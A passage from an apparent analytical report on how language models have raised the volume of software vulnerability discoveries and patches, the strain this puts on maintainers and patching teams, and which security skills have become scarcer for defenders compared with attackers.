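The ledger leaves out the flaws that Glasswing's members find and fix in their own products, and some members have fixed many. On 13 October, Microsoft released fixes for 1,413 flaws (Kovacs, 2026, *Microsoft Patches Record 1,413 Vulnerabilities, Including Exploited Windows Zero-Day*). Its previous record for a whole year was 1,261, set in 2020 (Krebs on Security, 2026, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*). September's batch had been nearly 1,000, about ten times the usual number, and the total for 2026 had passed 4,000. Microsoft credits language models with finding so many.

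Anthropic reported in May that one release from Palo Alto Networks, which makes security products, contained more than five times as many fixes as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before.

This is the best evidence for Carlini and colleagues' prediction. Microsoft got to all but one of the 1,413 flaws before any known attack. It can do this because it employs the people who understand its code. Many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers, who got the same increase in reports but no additional help.

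A fix also doesn't protect customers until they install it. Security specialists told Krebs on Security that batches of this size put extra strain on the teams who do that work, and an update that breaks a payroll system can do more immediate harm than a flaw nobody is exploiting. Publishing a fix shows attackers where to look, and a model like Mythos Preview can turn that information into an exploit within hours. A company that takes a month to install October's updates could be more exposed during that month than before Microsoft released them.

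The long-run argument still looks plausible for companies that can repair their own software and install updates automatically. For everyone else, it depends on repairs taking less work too, and by November there was little sign of that in open-source software. A record number of fixes doesn't show how many flaws remain. By early November the industry had recorded about twice as many flaws as in all of 2025, and nobody could say whether developers had fixed most of their old mistakes or only a small share.

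### Which skills have become scarcer

Knowing the standard tools, spotting a possible flaw in unfamiliar code and writing an exploit for a known flaw have all become less scarce relative to demand. A $7.50 model more than doubled the number of findings that trained testers produced in a day, and someone with no coding experience could find a real flaw in a WordPress plugin.

Skilled people still judge whether a finding is real and matters to a particular system, repair old software without breaking it, and decide which of a thousand updates to install first. These skills are in shorter supply relative to demand, because the amount of work has multiplied while the number of people who can do it has hardly changed. Models may take over some of this work too. Knowing when an agent has given up too early was useful with DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and may be much less useful with Astra. Responsibility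 for what an agent does to somebody else's network will be harder to hand over to a model, because the client needs a person or a company to answer for it.

Attackers need very little of the expertise that has become scarcer. They don't have to stay within an authorised scope or repair anything, and they can check a finding by trying it on a victim. Language models have increased the amount of work that requires judgement for professional testers and maintainers, but have greatly reduced it for attackers.
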